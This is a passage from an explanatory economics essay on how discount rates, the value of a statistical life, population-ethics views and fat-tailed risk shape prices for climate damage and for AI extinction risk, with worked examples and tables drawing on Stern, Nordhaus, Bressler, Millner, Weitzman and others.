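This exception covers most of the cases that matter to a regulator, since a safety rule is supposed to be such a measure. But part of the paradox remains if the danger is permanent. If p is 1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and cutting p by 0.01 percentage points adds only one year. The same cut adds 111 years if p starts at 0.1 percent. If the danger lasts only a decade or two, this effect disappears, and each percentage point of risk that a government removes protects the same long future, whether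 the total risk was 2 percent or 20 percent. Growiec and Prettner derive their result from theory and do not test whether people who hear about AI risk become less patient.

### Fast growth shrinks gradual harms

AI could also make people richer much faster. Nordhaus studied this possibility in a 2015 paper, years before today's AI models. According to the economist and blogger Michael Roberts, Nordhaus expected full automation by robots to take close to a century (Roberts (2026), in *William Nordhaus*). If growth speeds up sooner, it will change the present value of losses only a few decades away. The table shows what $1 million of damage in 30 years is worth today at different rates of growth.

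| Yearly growth in consumption per person | Stern's parameters | Nordhaus's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $217,000 | $32,000 |
| 1.5% | $619,000 | $259,000 |
| −1% | $1,310,000 | $1,160,000 |

When growth rises from 1.5 to 5 percent, Nordhaus's discount rate rises from 4.5 to 11.5 percent, and the present value of the loss falls to about an eighth of what it was. This makes sense if the people who lose the money are rich by then, because a family more than four times as well off as today can more easily absorb a higher electricity bill.

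But the people AI harms may not be the people it makes rich. A translator who loses her job to a chatbot might see her consumption fall by 1 percent a year while the average rises by 5 percent. The bottom row applies to her. Her discount rate is negative, so a dollar she loses in 30 years counts for more than a dollar today. An analyst who used the average growth rate would understate her loss because other people had become richer.

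Some harms also grow with the economy. If AI fraud always costs people 1 percent of their consumption, the loss in dollars grows at rate g. With an η of 1, that growth exactly cancels the effect of g on the discount rate. With Nordhaus's η of 2, faster growth still reduces the present value of the loss.

### A danger within 20 years

Discounting matters much less for a catastrophe that might come soon, if the analyst counts only people alive now. Suppose a disaster kills everyone 15 years from now, including a woman who would otherwise have lived another 40 years. Her loss is in wellbeing, so only δ applies. The loss is equivalent to 39 years of life today at Stern's 0.1 percent, and 24 years at Nordhaus's 1.5 percent. A government that would spend heavily to prevent the first loss would probably also spend heavily to prevent the second.

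Nordhaus's case for investing the money instead doesn't apply here, since extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

The choice of δ matters as much as ever for later generations. Suppose that population and wellbeing would otherwise stay at today's level, with no chance of extinction beyond the one already in Stern's δ. Losing everything from year 15 onward is then equivalent to losing 985 years of the world's wellbeing at its present level with Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, or 53 years with Nordhaus's 1.5 percent. The next 200 years contain 18 percent of the value of the entire future at Stern's rate and 95 percent at Nordhaus's.

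## How are the deaths of future people given a money value?

Economists have to give a future death a money value before they can discount it. Deaths from heat and cold are the largest part of the SCC in both DSCIM and GIVE, so this value strongly affects the total. Economists usually use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut.

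### What the number means

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Their VSL is therefore $10 million:

VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

EPA explains the term the same way, as the total a large group would pay to cut their risk enough to prevent one expected death among them.

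Economists mostly estimate this value from wages. If roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers whose yearly risk of death is lower by 1 in 10,000, the extra pay suggests how much roofers want in return for the risk. EPA's figure is based on 22 studies from 1974 to 1991. Seventeen used wage comparisons, and five used surveys of what people would pay for a lower risk. The result was $4.8 million per death in 1990, which EPA has since raised for inflation and income growth, to $10.05 million in 2020.

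The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) is misleading. Hardly anyone in the example could pay $10 million to escape certain death, and hardly anyone would accept that sum to be killed. Under EPA's guidance, the VSL does not apply to an identifiable person or to a very large change in one person's risk. Multiplying up the price of a small risk does not give the price of a large one, because people have limited money to spend on removing risk.

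But this disclaimer doesn't remove the ethical question. A risk of death is bad only because death is bad. Whatever it calls the number, a government that will spend up to $10 million to prevent one expected death among strangers has decided how much a death counts in its budget.

### From American workers to people in 2200

Few countries have good wage studies of their own, and nobody has any from 2200. EPA therefore starts from the US figure and adjusts it for income:

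VSL in country c and year t = $10.05 million × (y_c,t / y_US,2020)^ε

Here y is income per person, adjusted for price differences between countries. The income elasticity of the VSL, ε, is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. EPA sets ε at 1, which assumes that everyone would give up the same share of their income for the same gain in safety. If a worker earning $50,000 would pay $1,000, a worker earning $5,000 would pay $100.

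In a country with a tenth of the US income, the VSL is then about $1 million. It would be $3.2 million if ε were 0.5, and $320,000 if ε were 1.5. The same formula raises the VSL as people get richer. If US incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year, the American VSL reaches $45 million after a century.

### Discounting a death

A later death therefore starts with a larger value, which the analyst then discounts. The VSL grows at εg, and the Ramsey rule discounts it at δ + ηg:

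VSL₀ · e^(εgt) · e^(−(δ + ηg)t) = VSL₀ · e^(−(δ + (η − ε)g)t)

The present value of a death therefore falls at a rate of δ + (η − ε)g for each year it lies in the future, more slowly than the present value of a fixed sum of money. The table assumes growth of 1.5 percent a year and an ε of 1.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate for a fixed sum of money | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Effective discount rate for a death | 0.1% | 3.0% |
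| Value today of $10.05 million of property damage in 100 years | $2.0 million | $112,000 |
| Value today of a death in 100 years, where the VSL is now $10.05 million | $9.1 million | $500,000 |

With Stern's parameters, economic growth doesn't affect how much a future death counts, because richer people's higher spending on safety exactly offsets the lower value of each dollar to them. A future death counts for slightly less only because it comes later. With Nordhaus's η of 2, the value of a dollar falls faster as people get richer, so the death of someone twice as rich counts for half as much. EPA's central values, a δ of 0.2 percent and an η of 1.24, give an effective discount rate of about 0.6 percent.

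If AI raised growth to 5 percent, the discount rate for money would rise to 5.1 percent with Stern's parameters, but the effective rate for deaths would stay at 0.1 percent. With Nordhaus's parameters, the effective rate for deaths would rise to 6.5 percent.

The result also assumes that income in the victim's country grows as fast as average world income. EPA bases the discount rate on average world income but the VSL on national income. If income grew by 2.5 percent a year in a poor country and 1.5 percent worldwide, Stern's parameters would give an effective discount rate of −0.9 percent, and a later death there would count for more than a death today.

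### How many people does a ton kill?

DSCIM uses estimates of deaths from Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020), *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*. In their records from 40 countries, very cold and very hot days both raise death rates, especially among people over 64. Warming therefore saves lives in some places. They project that under high emissions, warming will raise the death rate in Accra by 17 percent by 2100 and lower it in Berlin by 15 percent.

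The researchers also allow for people protecting themselves. If nobody became richer or adapted, high emissions would add 221 deaths a year for every 100,000 people by 2100. With income growth and adaptation, the figure is 73, about as many as all cancers cause now. The evidence for this reduction is less certain than the evidence for the U-shaped curve, because it comes from comparing places that may differ in more than income and climate. They also estimate that one more very hot day is about 50 percent deadlier for older people in places without death records than in places with them.

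Protection also costs money, but the researchers can't observe everything that people spend on it. They therefore assume that people buy protection until the last dollar spent brings a dollar's worth of safety. This is a strong assumption for families that can't borrow enough to buy an air conditioner.

At a 2 percent discount rate, they value the deaths and the cost of adaptation at $36.6 per ton under high emissions, in 2019 dollars. The middle half of their results runs from −$7.8 to $73.0. Under moderate emissions, the estimate is $17.1, with a middle half from −$24.7 to $53.6. A negative result means the extra warming does more good than harm in money terms. About two-thirds of the discounted damage under high emissions comes after 2100, a period for which they had to extend their damage curves.

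These figures depend heavily on valuation choices. The $36.6 estimate uses a VSL adjusted for age, so the death of someone with few years left counts for less. Without that adjustment, the estimate is $65.1. In a related calculation, accounting for risk aversion raises the cost from $47.7 to $192.4, because a small share of the simulations have extremely bad outcomes. EPA also accounts for risk aversion, which probably helps explain why its own DSCIM figure for health is so much higher.

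Bressler counts the deaths before putting a price on them. His "mortality cost of carbon" is the number of deaths caused by emitting one more ton. He estimates that 7,309 tons emitted in 2025, the lifetime emissions of 5.7 average Americans, will cause one death by 2300. At this rate, a rule that keeps 10 million tons out of the air prevents about 1,370 deaths. If people stay as vulnerable to heat as they are now, 2,542 tons are enough to cause one death, and the same rule prevents about 3,930.

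Low-income and lower-middle-income countries account for 83 percent of these deaths, and Europe for only 2 percent. The estimate covers deaths from heat and cold but not from floods, hunger, war or infectious disease. Bressler's earlier figure, in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2020), was one death by 2100 for every 4,262 tons. That model assumed 4.1°C of warming by 2100, while the median in the newer model is just over 2°C.

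### Four prices for the same deaths

Because most of the victims live in poor countries, the SCC depends heavily on how their lives are valued. Bressler calculates the SCC for 2025 using four ways of valuing lives, keeping the deaths, δ and η fixed.

| Method | SCC per ton | Part due to deaths |
|---|---|---|
| VSL proportional to each country's income, as EPA does | $237 | $145 |
| One VSL for everyone, at the world average | $380 | $287 |
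| Equity weighting | $3,567 | $2,723 |
| Equity weighting with extra weight on the wellbeing of the worst off | $11,839 | $10,880 |

A rule that cuts emissions by 10 million tons at a cost of $3 billion fails a cost-benefit test under EPA's method, but passes if the same value of a statistical life (VSL) is used for everyone.

Equity weighting means counting a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. Bressler multiplies each loss by (y / y_ref)^(−η), where y_ref is a reference income, here the US average, and η is 1.4. In a country with a tenth of that income, a lost dollar counts as $25, and a death, which EPA would value at about $1 million, counts as $25 million. This is more than the value given to an American death, because η is larger than ε. If the two were equal, every death in a given year would count the same.

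The last method, prioritarian weighting, goes further than equity weighting, which treats a gain in wellbeing as equally valuable whoever gets it. Prioritarian weighting gives the gain more value if the person is badly off. Bressler knows of no government that uses this method in its cost-benefit analysis.

Much of the jump from $380 to $3,567 comes from a change of units. Equity weighting gives $3,567 in dollars as an average American values them, but $574 if average world income is the reference. Both figures lead to the same decision if the analyst weights the costs in the same way. With the $574 figure, $1 billion paid by Americans on average incomes would count as only about $160 million, so comparing $574 with unweighted American costs would mix units.

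The size of the increase also varies between studies. Bressler's US-based figure is 15 times the one from EPA's method, while *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*, an article from Resources for the Future, reports a factor of eight.

### Should a poor person's death count for less?

Bressler calculates that EPA's method gives one death in Europe the same value as 29 deaths in Niger. Governments had already fought over a 1995 draft chapter for the UN's climate panel that valued a death in a rich country at ten times a death in a poor one. Bressler and Heal (2022) report in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* that India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and that the panel's summary for policymakers implicitly rejected it. Michigan Public (2023) reported that EPA's decision to scale values by income was also controversial.

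EPA replies that the VSL measures what people are willing to pay and is not a judgment of what their lives are worth. Its science advisers add that using a higher value than people would choose for themselves can hurt them. Suppose the people of a poor village would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death among them. A government that taxes them $5 million to prevent it takes money they would rather spend on food or school.

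This is a good argument when the people who gain the safety also pay for it. Bressler and Heal accept it then, and also when the tax system compensates those who lose. Neither condition holds for carbon. If Americans pay to cut their emissions, people in Niger get a lower risk of death at no cost to themselves, so nobody is making them buy more safety than they want. And no world tax authority will make Americans who keep emitting compensate anyone in Niger.

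EPA also appeals to the Kaldor–Hicks criterion. A policy passes this test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so. Suppose some emissions are worth $2 million to American drivers and cause one death in a country where the VSL is $1 million. The emissions pass because the drivers could pay $1 million in compensation and still gain, even though they actually pay nothing.

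The test also has a logical problem. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change from one state of the economy to another can pass the test, and that reversing the change can then pass it too. Bressler and Heal point out that EPA's figures do not strictly meet the test anyway, because they are in dollars adjusted for local prices, which nobody can use to pay compensation.

EPA is also inconsistent in how it treats income. US agencies use the same VSL for rich and poor Americans, even though rich Americans would pay more for safety. But with EPA's central parameters, a death counts for more if the victim lives in a richer country than others alive at the time, and for less if she is richer because she lives later. The discount rate adjusts for a dollar being worth less to richer people when comparing different years, but EPA makes no such adjustment when comparing countries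 in the same year.

Using one value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone would fix the most obvious unfairness of scaling values by income, but it creates a distortion. It raises the value of a farmer's life in Niger but not the value of her harvest, so an analyst might favor a policy that prevents a few deaths over one that saves crops the farmer cares about more. Bressler and Heal compare three approaches (values scaled by income, one value for all, and equity weights on every kind of loss) and prefer the third because it avoids this distortion. The German government already uses equity weights in its carbon estimates. In a revised version of their paper, *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, Bressler and Heal emphasize more strongly that every method includes a value judgment, and ask analysts to report the number of deaths before pricing them.

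For carbon, the case against EPA's method is stronger than the case for it. Poor people are willing to pay less for safety because they have less money, so the amount they would pay doesn't measure how much they want to live.

### Extra deaths and missing lives

All of these methods value extra deaths in a population whose size the modeler has already projected, and in EPA's calculation the extra ton of carbon dioxide doesn't change that size. The same approach could work if, for example, a faulty medical AI system raised a country's death rate for some years.

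The carbon method subtracts total deaths in one scenario from total deaths in another, which gives the wrong answer for extinction. Suppose the world's population would otherwise stay at 8 billion, with 100 million deaths a year, or 20 billion over the next 200 years. If a catastrophe kills everyone 15 years from now, 1.5 billion people will die before it and 8 billion in it, for a total of 9.5 billion. That is 10.5 billion fewer deaths than without the catastrophe. Extinction would therefore be counted as a large benefit, because people who are never born add nothing to the death total.

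A sensible analyst would count only the people alive at the time of the catastrophe and use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to price a small change in their risk. The total would then include nothing for later generations. The VSL also doesn't measure what people would pay for humanity to continue after them, because it is inferred from workers who accept lower pay in exchange for their own safety.

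To value people who never come to exist, an economist has to decide how much better it is to live than never to have lived. Economists can't get that from wage studies, because every worker in them already exists. A model doesn't solve the problem just by letting the population change. In Bressler's 2020 model, climate deaths make the later population smaller, but he still sets the loss from each death to match estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL).

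## Why can standard climate models not say how bad extinction would be?

Climate modelers rarely have to decide how much better it is to live than never to have lived, because they fix the number of people in advance. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, note that the leading models behind the SCC all work this way. The modeler enters a population projection that stays the same whatever climate policy she tests, so warming can make people in the model poorer but can't reduce how many of them exist.

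### A constant that changes nothing

DICE ranks policies by adding up everyone's wellbeing, or utility, over time:

W = Σ N_t · u(c_t) / (1 + δ)^t

N_t is the number of people alive in year t, and u(c_t) is the utility of someone with that year's average consumption. Suppose a modeler adds a constant, b, to everyone's utility. W then rises by:

b · Σ N_t / (1 + δ)^t

Climate policy affects neither N_t nor δ, so every policy's total rises by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was.

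Suppose a model has two generations of equal size, no discounting, and utility equal to ln(c) + b, where c is consumption per person and b is a constant. A carbon tax lowers consumption per person from $10,000 to $9,900 in the first generation and raises it from $19,700 to $20,000 in the second. With b at 0, the tax raises the sum of the two utilities from 19.099 to 19.104. With b at −8, it raises the sum from 3.099 to 3.104. The gain is 0.005 either way, so the value of b doesn't affect which tax is best.

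Modelers can therefore set the zero of utility wherever they like. In the 2013 version of DICE, it is at a GDP of $3,775 per person. Taken literally, this means adding a person who lives on less makes the world worse. Nobody had to defend that claim, because any other number would give the same SCC, as Scovronick and colleagues explain in their appendix. Stern's allowance for extinction doesn't change this, because climate policy could not raise or lower the risk in his model.

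### When a policy can end humanity

The choice of zero, known as utility normalization, starts to matter when a policy affects survival. An extinct population has no utility to add up, so it scores zero. The value of b determines how far above zero a surviving population scores.

Suppose a new technology would double everyone's consumption but has a probability p of killing everyone. Without it, each person has a utility of ln c + b. With it, each has a utility of ln 2 + ln c + b if humanity survives, and zero otherwise. Society should accept the technology if:

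(1 − p) · (ln 2 + ln c + b) > ln c + b

Solving for p gives:

p < ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln c + b)

The table applies this to people who consume $10,000 a year. Each row uses a different b, and the left column shows the income at which utility is zero for that b.

| Income at which utility is zero | ln c + b | Highest acceptable p | Gain from the carbon tax above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67 | 5 | 12% | 0.005 |
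| $1,353 | 2 | 26% | 0.005 |
| $3,679 | 1 | 41% | 0.005 |

Someone who used DICE's zero-utility consumption level of $3,775 to value extinction would accept a 42 percent chance of it to double their income. Even the choice of units can change the answer. Measuring consumption in thousands of dollars instead of dollars lowers ln c by 6.9, which doesn't affect the carbon tax but makes extinction look much less bad unless the modeler raises b to match. With an η of 2, the usual utility formula is −1/c, which is negative at every income, so without b the model would rank extinction above any human future.

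### Getting b from the value of a statistical life

Workers' choices about risk give some evidence about b. Suppose someone with yearly consumption c would pay up to x dollars to avoid a small probability q of losing a year of life. With logarithmic utility, each dollar is worth 1/c to her and the year is worth ln c + b, so x/c = q · (ln c + b). Dividing by q shows that ln c + b equals the dollar value of a year of life, x/q, divided by her yearly consumption.

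Without discounting, an American with 40 years left and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million values each year at $250,000. If she consumes $50,000 a year, ln c + b is 5, and the highest acceptable p is 12 percent. If her VSL were $2 million, ln c + b would be 1, and the highest acceptable p would be 41 percent. Charles Jones also uses the VSL to set the value of being alive when he prices AI extinction risk.

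This method assumes that dying and never existing are equally bad compared with being alive. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, point out that the value of avoiding extinction closely resembles the VSL mathematically but concerns adding people to a population, whereas the VSL concerns longer lives for existing people. A worker who fears death has children to raise and plans to finish, which someone who is never conceived does not, so the VSL may overstate what is lost when a life never begins.

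The method also assumes that b is the same for everyone, which conflicts with how EPA scales the VSL. Under EPA's formula, a worker who consumes $5,000 a year has a VSL of $1 million, so a year of her life is worth five times her annual consumption, just as it is for the American. But ln 5,000 is 2.3 lower than ln 50,000, so her b has to be 2.3 higher. Using the American's b for both raises the poorer worker's limit from 12 to 20 percent, while using the poorer worker's b for both lowers the American's limit to 9 percent.

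The VSL also doesn't show how utility rises at incomes far above today's. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. A thousandfold increase would justify a p of up to 58 percent for the American in the example. With an η of 2 and the same VSL, even unlimited consumption would justify no more than 17 percent. This difference matters for AI because it might make people extremely rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a social planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and might give up the technology if some risk remained. The second finding reverses only if utility has no upper limit.

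### Treating extinction as extreme poverty

Another approach is to choose a level of consumption that is as bad as the catastrophe and set utility to zero there. *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015) does this in a model where pollution raises the yearly chance of an irreversible collapse. In a 2013 working-paper version, people start out consuming about $6,500 a year, and a collapse would leave them with the equivalent of $1,000. Bommier and colleagues then lower that to $500, and finally to $10, which they associate with human extinction.

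Lowering the consumption level treated as equivalent to extinction from $1,000 to $500 makes little difference to the best climate policy. Lowering it to $10 calls for much deeper emission cuts, about as deep as if the danger from pollution were 100 times greater. This is because the utility function used by Bommier and colleagues makes a year of life at $6,500 worth about 180 times as much when that level is $10 as when it is $1,000. Lowering the level to $1 would multiply that value by roughly another 13. No observation could show whether extinction is more like living on $10 or on $1, so the figures can only be illustrative, which is how Bommier and colleagues present them.

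Bommier and colleagues' main result concerns attitudes to risk. In the standard approach, the planner discounts later utility and is neutral toward risks to the discounted total. In their alternative, the planner has no pure time preference but dislikes risk to total utility. This planner would prefer 200 more years of civilization for certain to an even chance of 100 or 300. They choose the parameters so that both approaches fit the same economy when pollution carries no risk of collapse.

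Once pollution does carry that risk, the two approaches give very different results. In a steady economy with the same consumption, risk and overall discount rate, reducing p is worth (1 + δ/p) times as much under the alternative. With a δ of 1.5 percent and a p of 0.01 percent a year, that is 151 times as much. In the working paper's simulations, switching to the alternative changes policy about as much as multiplying the danger by 100, but the difference nearly disappears when δ is 0.1 percent. Both approaches match market interest rates equally well, so those rates can't be used to determine which is right.

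### Three ways to compare populations

A value for one life doesn't give a value for extinction, because extinction changes how many people ever live. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for comparing populations of different sizes.

Suppose ten people are alive, each with a wellbeing of 5.5 on a scale where zero is a life just worth living. They can pay for a safety program that would lower their wellbeing to 5 each and allow 90 more people to live later, at 3 each. Without the program, the ten live out their lives and humanity ends.

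| View | What it measures | With the program | Without it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of wellbeing | 320 | 55 | Survival |
| Average | Wellbeing per person who ever lives | 3.2 | 5.5 | Extinction |
| Critical-level, with the level at 2 | The sum of each person's wellbeing minus 2 | 120 | 35 | Survival |
| Critical-level, with the level at 4 | The sum of each person's wellbeing minus 4 | −80 | 15 | Extinction |

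Someone who thinks that possible people cannot be wronged by never existing would count only the ten, and reject the program.

The average view doesn't always favor extinction. If the 90 later people had a wellbeing of 7, the average with the program would be 6.8, and all the views in the table would support the program. The views disagree when later people would have lives that are worth living but worse than those of people today.

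The critical level, α, is how good a life must be before adding it improves the world. Subtracting α from everyone's wellbeing has the same effect on the calculation as lowering b by α. But α is different from the zero point, which is the level of wellbeing above which a life is good for the person living it. The VSL is at best evidence about the zero point, not about α.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds problems with all three views:

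- On the total view, 6,000 people with a wellbeing of 0.1 are better than 100 people with a wellbeing of 5. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.
- On the average view, adding someone with a wellbeing of −5 improves a world in which everyone else is at −10.
- With a critical level of 2, 100 people at 1 are worse than a single person at −1, even though all of the 100 have lives worth living.

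Millner finds the last problem easiest to accept and prefers the critical-level view. He argues that public debate should set α, which must be high enough to avoid something close to the repugnant conclusion, but not too high.

Millner also uses this view to criticize Weitzman's 2009 argument that a small chance of consumption falling almost to zero could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman's formula includes utility per person but not population, so Millner reads it as an average view. He calls it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero while ignoring the effect on population. With an η of 3, a tenfold fall in consumption makes each survivor's utility about 100 times worse. If the population also shrinks by more than a factor of 100, the survivors' total utility gets closer to zero. Counting people therefore makes catastrophes weigh less in the total,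 although Millner can't rule out an infinite result if utility falls faster than population.

### How much the choice affects climate policy

Population ethics can change the SCC even if nobody's existence depends on policy. Scovronick and colleagues ran DICE with the United Nations' high and low population projections, which assume half a child more or fewer per woman than the central projection. On the total view, the SCC for 2025 is 85 percent higher with the high projection, mostly because the same warming harms more people. On their version of the average view, it is only 5 percent higher. On the total view, switching projections changes the SCC about as much as changing δ from 1.5 to 0.1 percent.

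The critical-level view would give the same SCC as the total view because population is still fixed in these runs. In the safety program example, however, a critical level of 4 leads to the opposite choice from the total view.

Their average view also differs from the one in the table. They calculate average wellbeing in each period and add up the discounted averages. Without discounting, the safety program then scores 5 + 3 = 8 against 5.5, so survival ranks higher. Two modelers who both say they use the average view could therefore disagree about whether extinction is bad.

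Méjean and colleagues let climate policy change the chance of extinction. They assume a background chance of 0.1 percent a year and add a small amount for each degree of warming above 1°C. They apply no pure time preference and compare three policies: continuing past emission trends, limiting warming to 3°C, and limiting it to 2°C.

With an η of 1.5, the 2°C policy is best under the total view even if each degree adds only one in 10 million to the yearly p. Under the average view, taken over everyone who ever lives, it is best only when each degree adds about one in 100,000. Above that, it is best under both views and under the compromises between them that Méjean and colleagues tested. But views that agree on the best of three policies can still imply different prices, and a regulator needs a price to weigh a rule that costs $1 billion.

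A higher η can push the choice in either direction. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, a later version of the paper, explains that a higher η reduces both the welfare lost when people today consume less and the welfare gained from a lower risk of extinction. The figures for added risk per degree are also assumptions, not estimates. Méjean and colleagues say there is little if any evidence even for the background rate, which they took from Stern.

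They also had to run their model for 10,000 years, because stopping earlier could wrongly favor doing nothing. DICE runs for 300 years. If p is 0.1 percent a year and there is no other discounting, about three-quarters of humanity's expected future comes after year 300.

### What a modeler has to disclose

Anyone who publishes a price for extinction risk should state the income at which utility is zero. Readers can judge whether a life on $67 a year is worth living much more easily than whether b should be −4.2. If that income is derived from a value of a statistical life (VSL), the modeler should say whose VSL it is and also show the price with at least one other plausible value.

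The modeler needs to list the critical level on its own line, even if it is zero, because a critical level of zero amounts to the total view. A modeler who uses an average has to say whether it covers each period separately or everyone who ever lives, and one who counts only people now alive should say so next to the price. The modeler should also list the planner's attitude to risk, the year in which the calculation stops, and whether the policy changes p or only consumption. If a model's SCC closely matches EPA's, that isn't evidence for any of these choices, since the SCC would be the same wherever the modeler put the zero.

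## When does a price based on marginal damage stop working?

The zero point of utility cancels out of the social cost of carbon because the two model runs describe almost the same world. A price calculated this way is reliable only for changes that leave the two worlds almost the same.

Mathematically, the SCC is a slope. Cai describes it as a marginal rate of substitution, the amount of extra consumption that would make up for the welfare lost to one more ton:

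SCC = −(∂W/∂E) / (∂W/∂C)

W is total welfare, E is emissions and C is consumption. The top of the fraction is the effect on welfare of one more ton of emissions, and the bottom is the effect of one more dollar of consumption. Both depend on the modeler's projections of income, growth and population. A rule that prevents 10 million tons of emissions changes the temperature by a few millionths of a degree and leaves those projections unchanged. The slope is therefore accurate for that rule even if climate change as a whole turns out to be disastrous.

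### Slope times quantity

The DICE-2023 damage formula, which squares the temperature, shows what happens with larger changes. At 3°C of warming, the slope for a $100 trillion economy is $2.08 trillion of yearly damage per degree.

| Change in warming | Slope times change | Actual change in yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C to 3.001°C | $2.080 billion more | $2.081 billion more |
| 3°C to 4°C | $2.1 trillion more | $2.4 trillion more |
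| 3°C to 6°C | $6.2 trillion more | $9.4 trillion more |
| 3°C to 0°C | $6.2 trillion less | $3.1 trillion less |

Multiplying marginal damage by the temperature change gives only a tiny error for a thousandth of a degree. It underestimates the damage from another 3°C of warming by a third, and gives twice the actual benefit of undoing all the warming.

Utility is curved too, so the same problem would arise even if damage rose in a straight line. *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2013) calls a project non-marginal if it changes consumption per person too much for a straight line to approximate the change in utility. With an η of 1, a straight line overstates the benefit of a one-time 10 percent gain in consumption by about 5 percent and understates the harm from losing half of consumption by 28 percent.

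Dietz and Hepburn used DICE to assess a policy that would hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, one and a half times its preindustrial level, over 200 years. A conventional analysis takes future growth as given, sets the discount rate from it, and adds up the discounted benefits. But a policy this large changes growth. With a δ of 1 percent and an η of 0.5, the conventional answer was about $25 trillion too low, an error of roughly 30 percent. With an η of 1, the conventional method rejected the policy on two of the three growth paths they tried, although a full comparison of welfare with and without it showed a small gain. (They warn against trusting any such model about very small gains.)

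A project can also be non-marginal for one country. The Nam Theun II dam in Laos cost up to about $240 million a year to build, when the whole country consumed about $2.5 billion a year. For η between 3 and 3.75, the conventional method could lead to the wrong decision on the dam.

Some gradual harms from AI could be this large. If chatbots displace a few hundred translators, an analyst can multiply the average loss by the number of translators. But if AI displaces a large share of all workers, wages, prices and growth will change, and the loss per worker measured beforehand will no longer apply. The analyst can instead compare the whole economy with and without the change, which is more work but doesn't require a new theory.

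### Can expected damage be infinite?

A small chance of an enormous loss creates a different problem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem, which states that under certain assumptions the expected value of one more dollar in a damaged future has no upper limit.

Weitzman started from climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Averaging 22 studies, he found about a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 7°C. After allowing for the gases that warming soils and permafrost would release, he put the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming at 5 percent, and of more than 20°C at 1 percent. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates." The UN climate panel has since narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, from 2–4.5°C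 in 2007 to 2.5–4°C in 2021. But that range covers only about two-thirds of the probability, and Weitzman was worried about warming above it.

Uncertainty about warming makes it uncertain how much people will be able to consume. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If researchers knew the width of the curve, extreme losses would be too improbable to matter much. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of studies, and the curve may be wider than they think. An outcome at least five estimated standard deviations below the average has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million if the estimate is right. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true standard deviation is twice as large, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,600. Averaging over all possible widths produces a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls slowly as losses grow.

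Marginal utility, the value of an extra dollar, rises as people get poorer. With an η of 2, it rises a hundredfold each time consumption falls by 90%. The table compares this increase with how fast the probability falls in two invented distributions.

| Fall in consumption, as a share of today's | Marginal utility is multiplied by | Thin tail: probability is divided by | Fat tail: probability is divided by |
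|---|---|---|---|
| From a tenth to a hundredth | 100 | 4.5 | 1,024 |
| From a thousandth to a ten-thousandth | 100 | 33 | 18 |
| From a millionth to a ten-millionth | 100 | 665 | 4.7 |

Each outcome contributes its probability times its marginal utility to the expected value of a dollar. With the thin tail, probability eventually falls faster than marginal utility rises, so the total is finite. With the fat tail, each further step down eventually contributes more than the one before, so the total is infinite. More studies make this growth start further out, but the total stays infinite because no finite number of studies can determine the width exactly. A higher δ only multiplies that infinite total by a fixed fraction, which leaves it infinite.

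### Putting a floor under consumption

Taken literally, the theorem would justify giving up almost everything today to protect the future. Nordhaus and Pindyck both rejected that conclusion. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck objected that it makes little sense for marginal utility to rise without limit. If marginal utility has any upper limit, the expected value of a dollar is finite even with a fat tail.

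Weitzman had already included such a limit. He set a floor on consumption, below which people die, and tied it to a parameter, λ. Here λ is like the value of a statistical life (VSL), but for the survival of civilization and measured in multiples of a person's consumption. If λ is 100, people would pay about 1 percent of their consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk. With an η of 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption if λ is 100, and about 0.1 percent if λ is 1,000.

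Pindyck's reply removes the infinite price, but the answer now depends on the floor. If the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption, an extra dollar there is worth 10,000 times what it is worth today. At 0.1 percent, it is worth a million times as much. If a dollar today is worth 1, a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending up at the floor therefore adds 1 to the expected value of a future dollar in the first case and 100 in the second. Nobody has evidence that could settle which floor is right, so the reply doesn't give a usable price.

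Pindyck also showed that with a limit in place, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, a 5 percent chance of losing 80 percent of consumption adds 1.25 to the expected value of a dollar, which is more than the 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin adds with the higher floor. An analyst who focuses on the most extreme outcomes may overlook bad ones that are much more likely.

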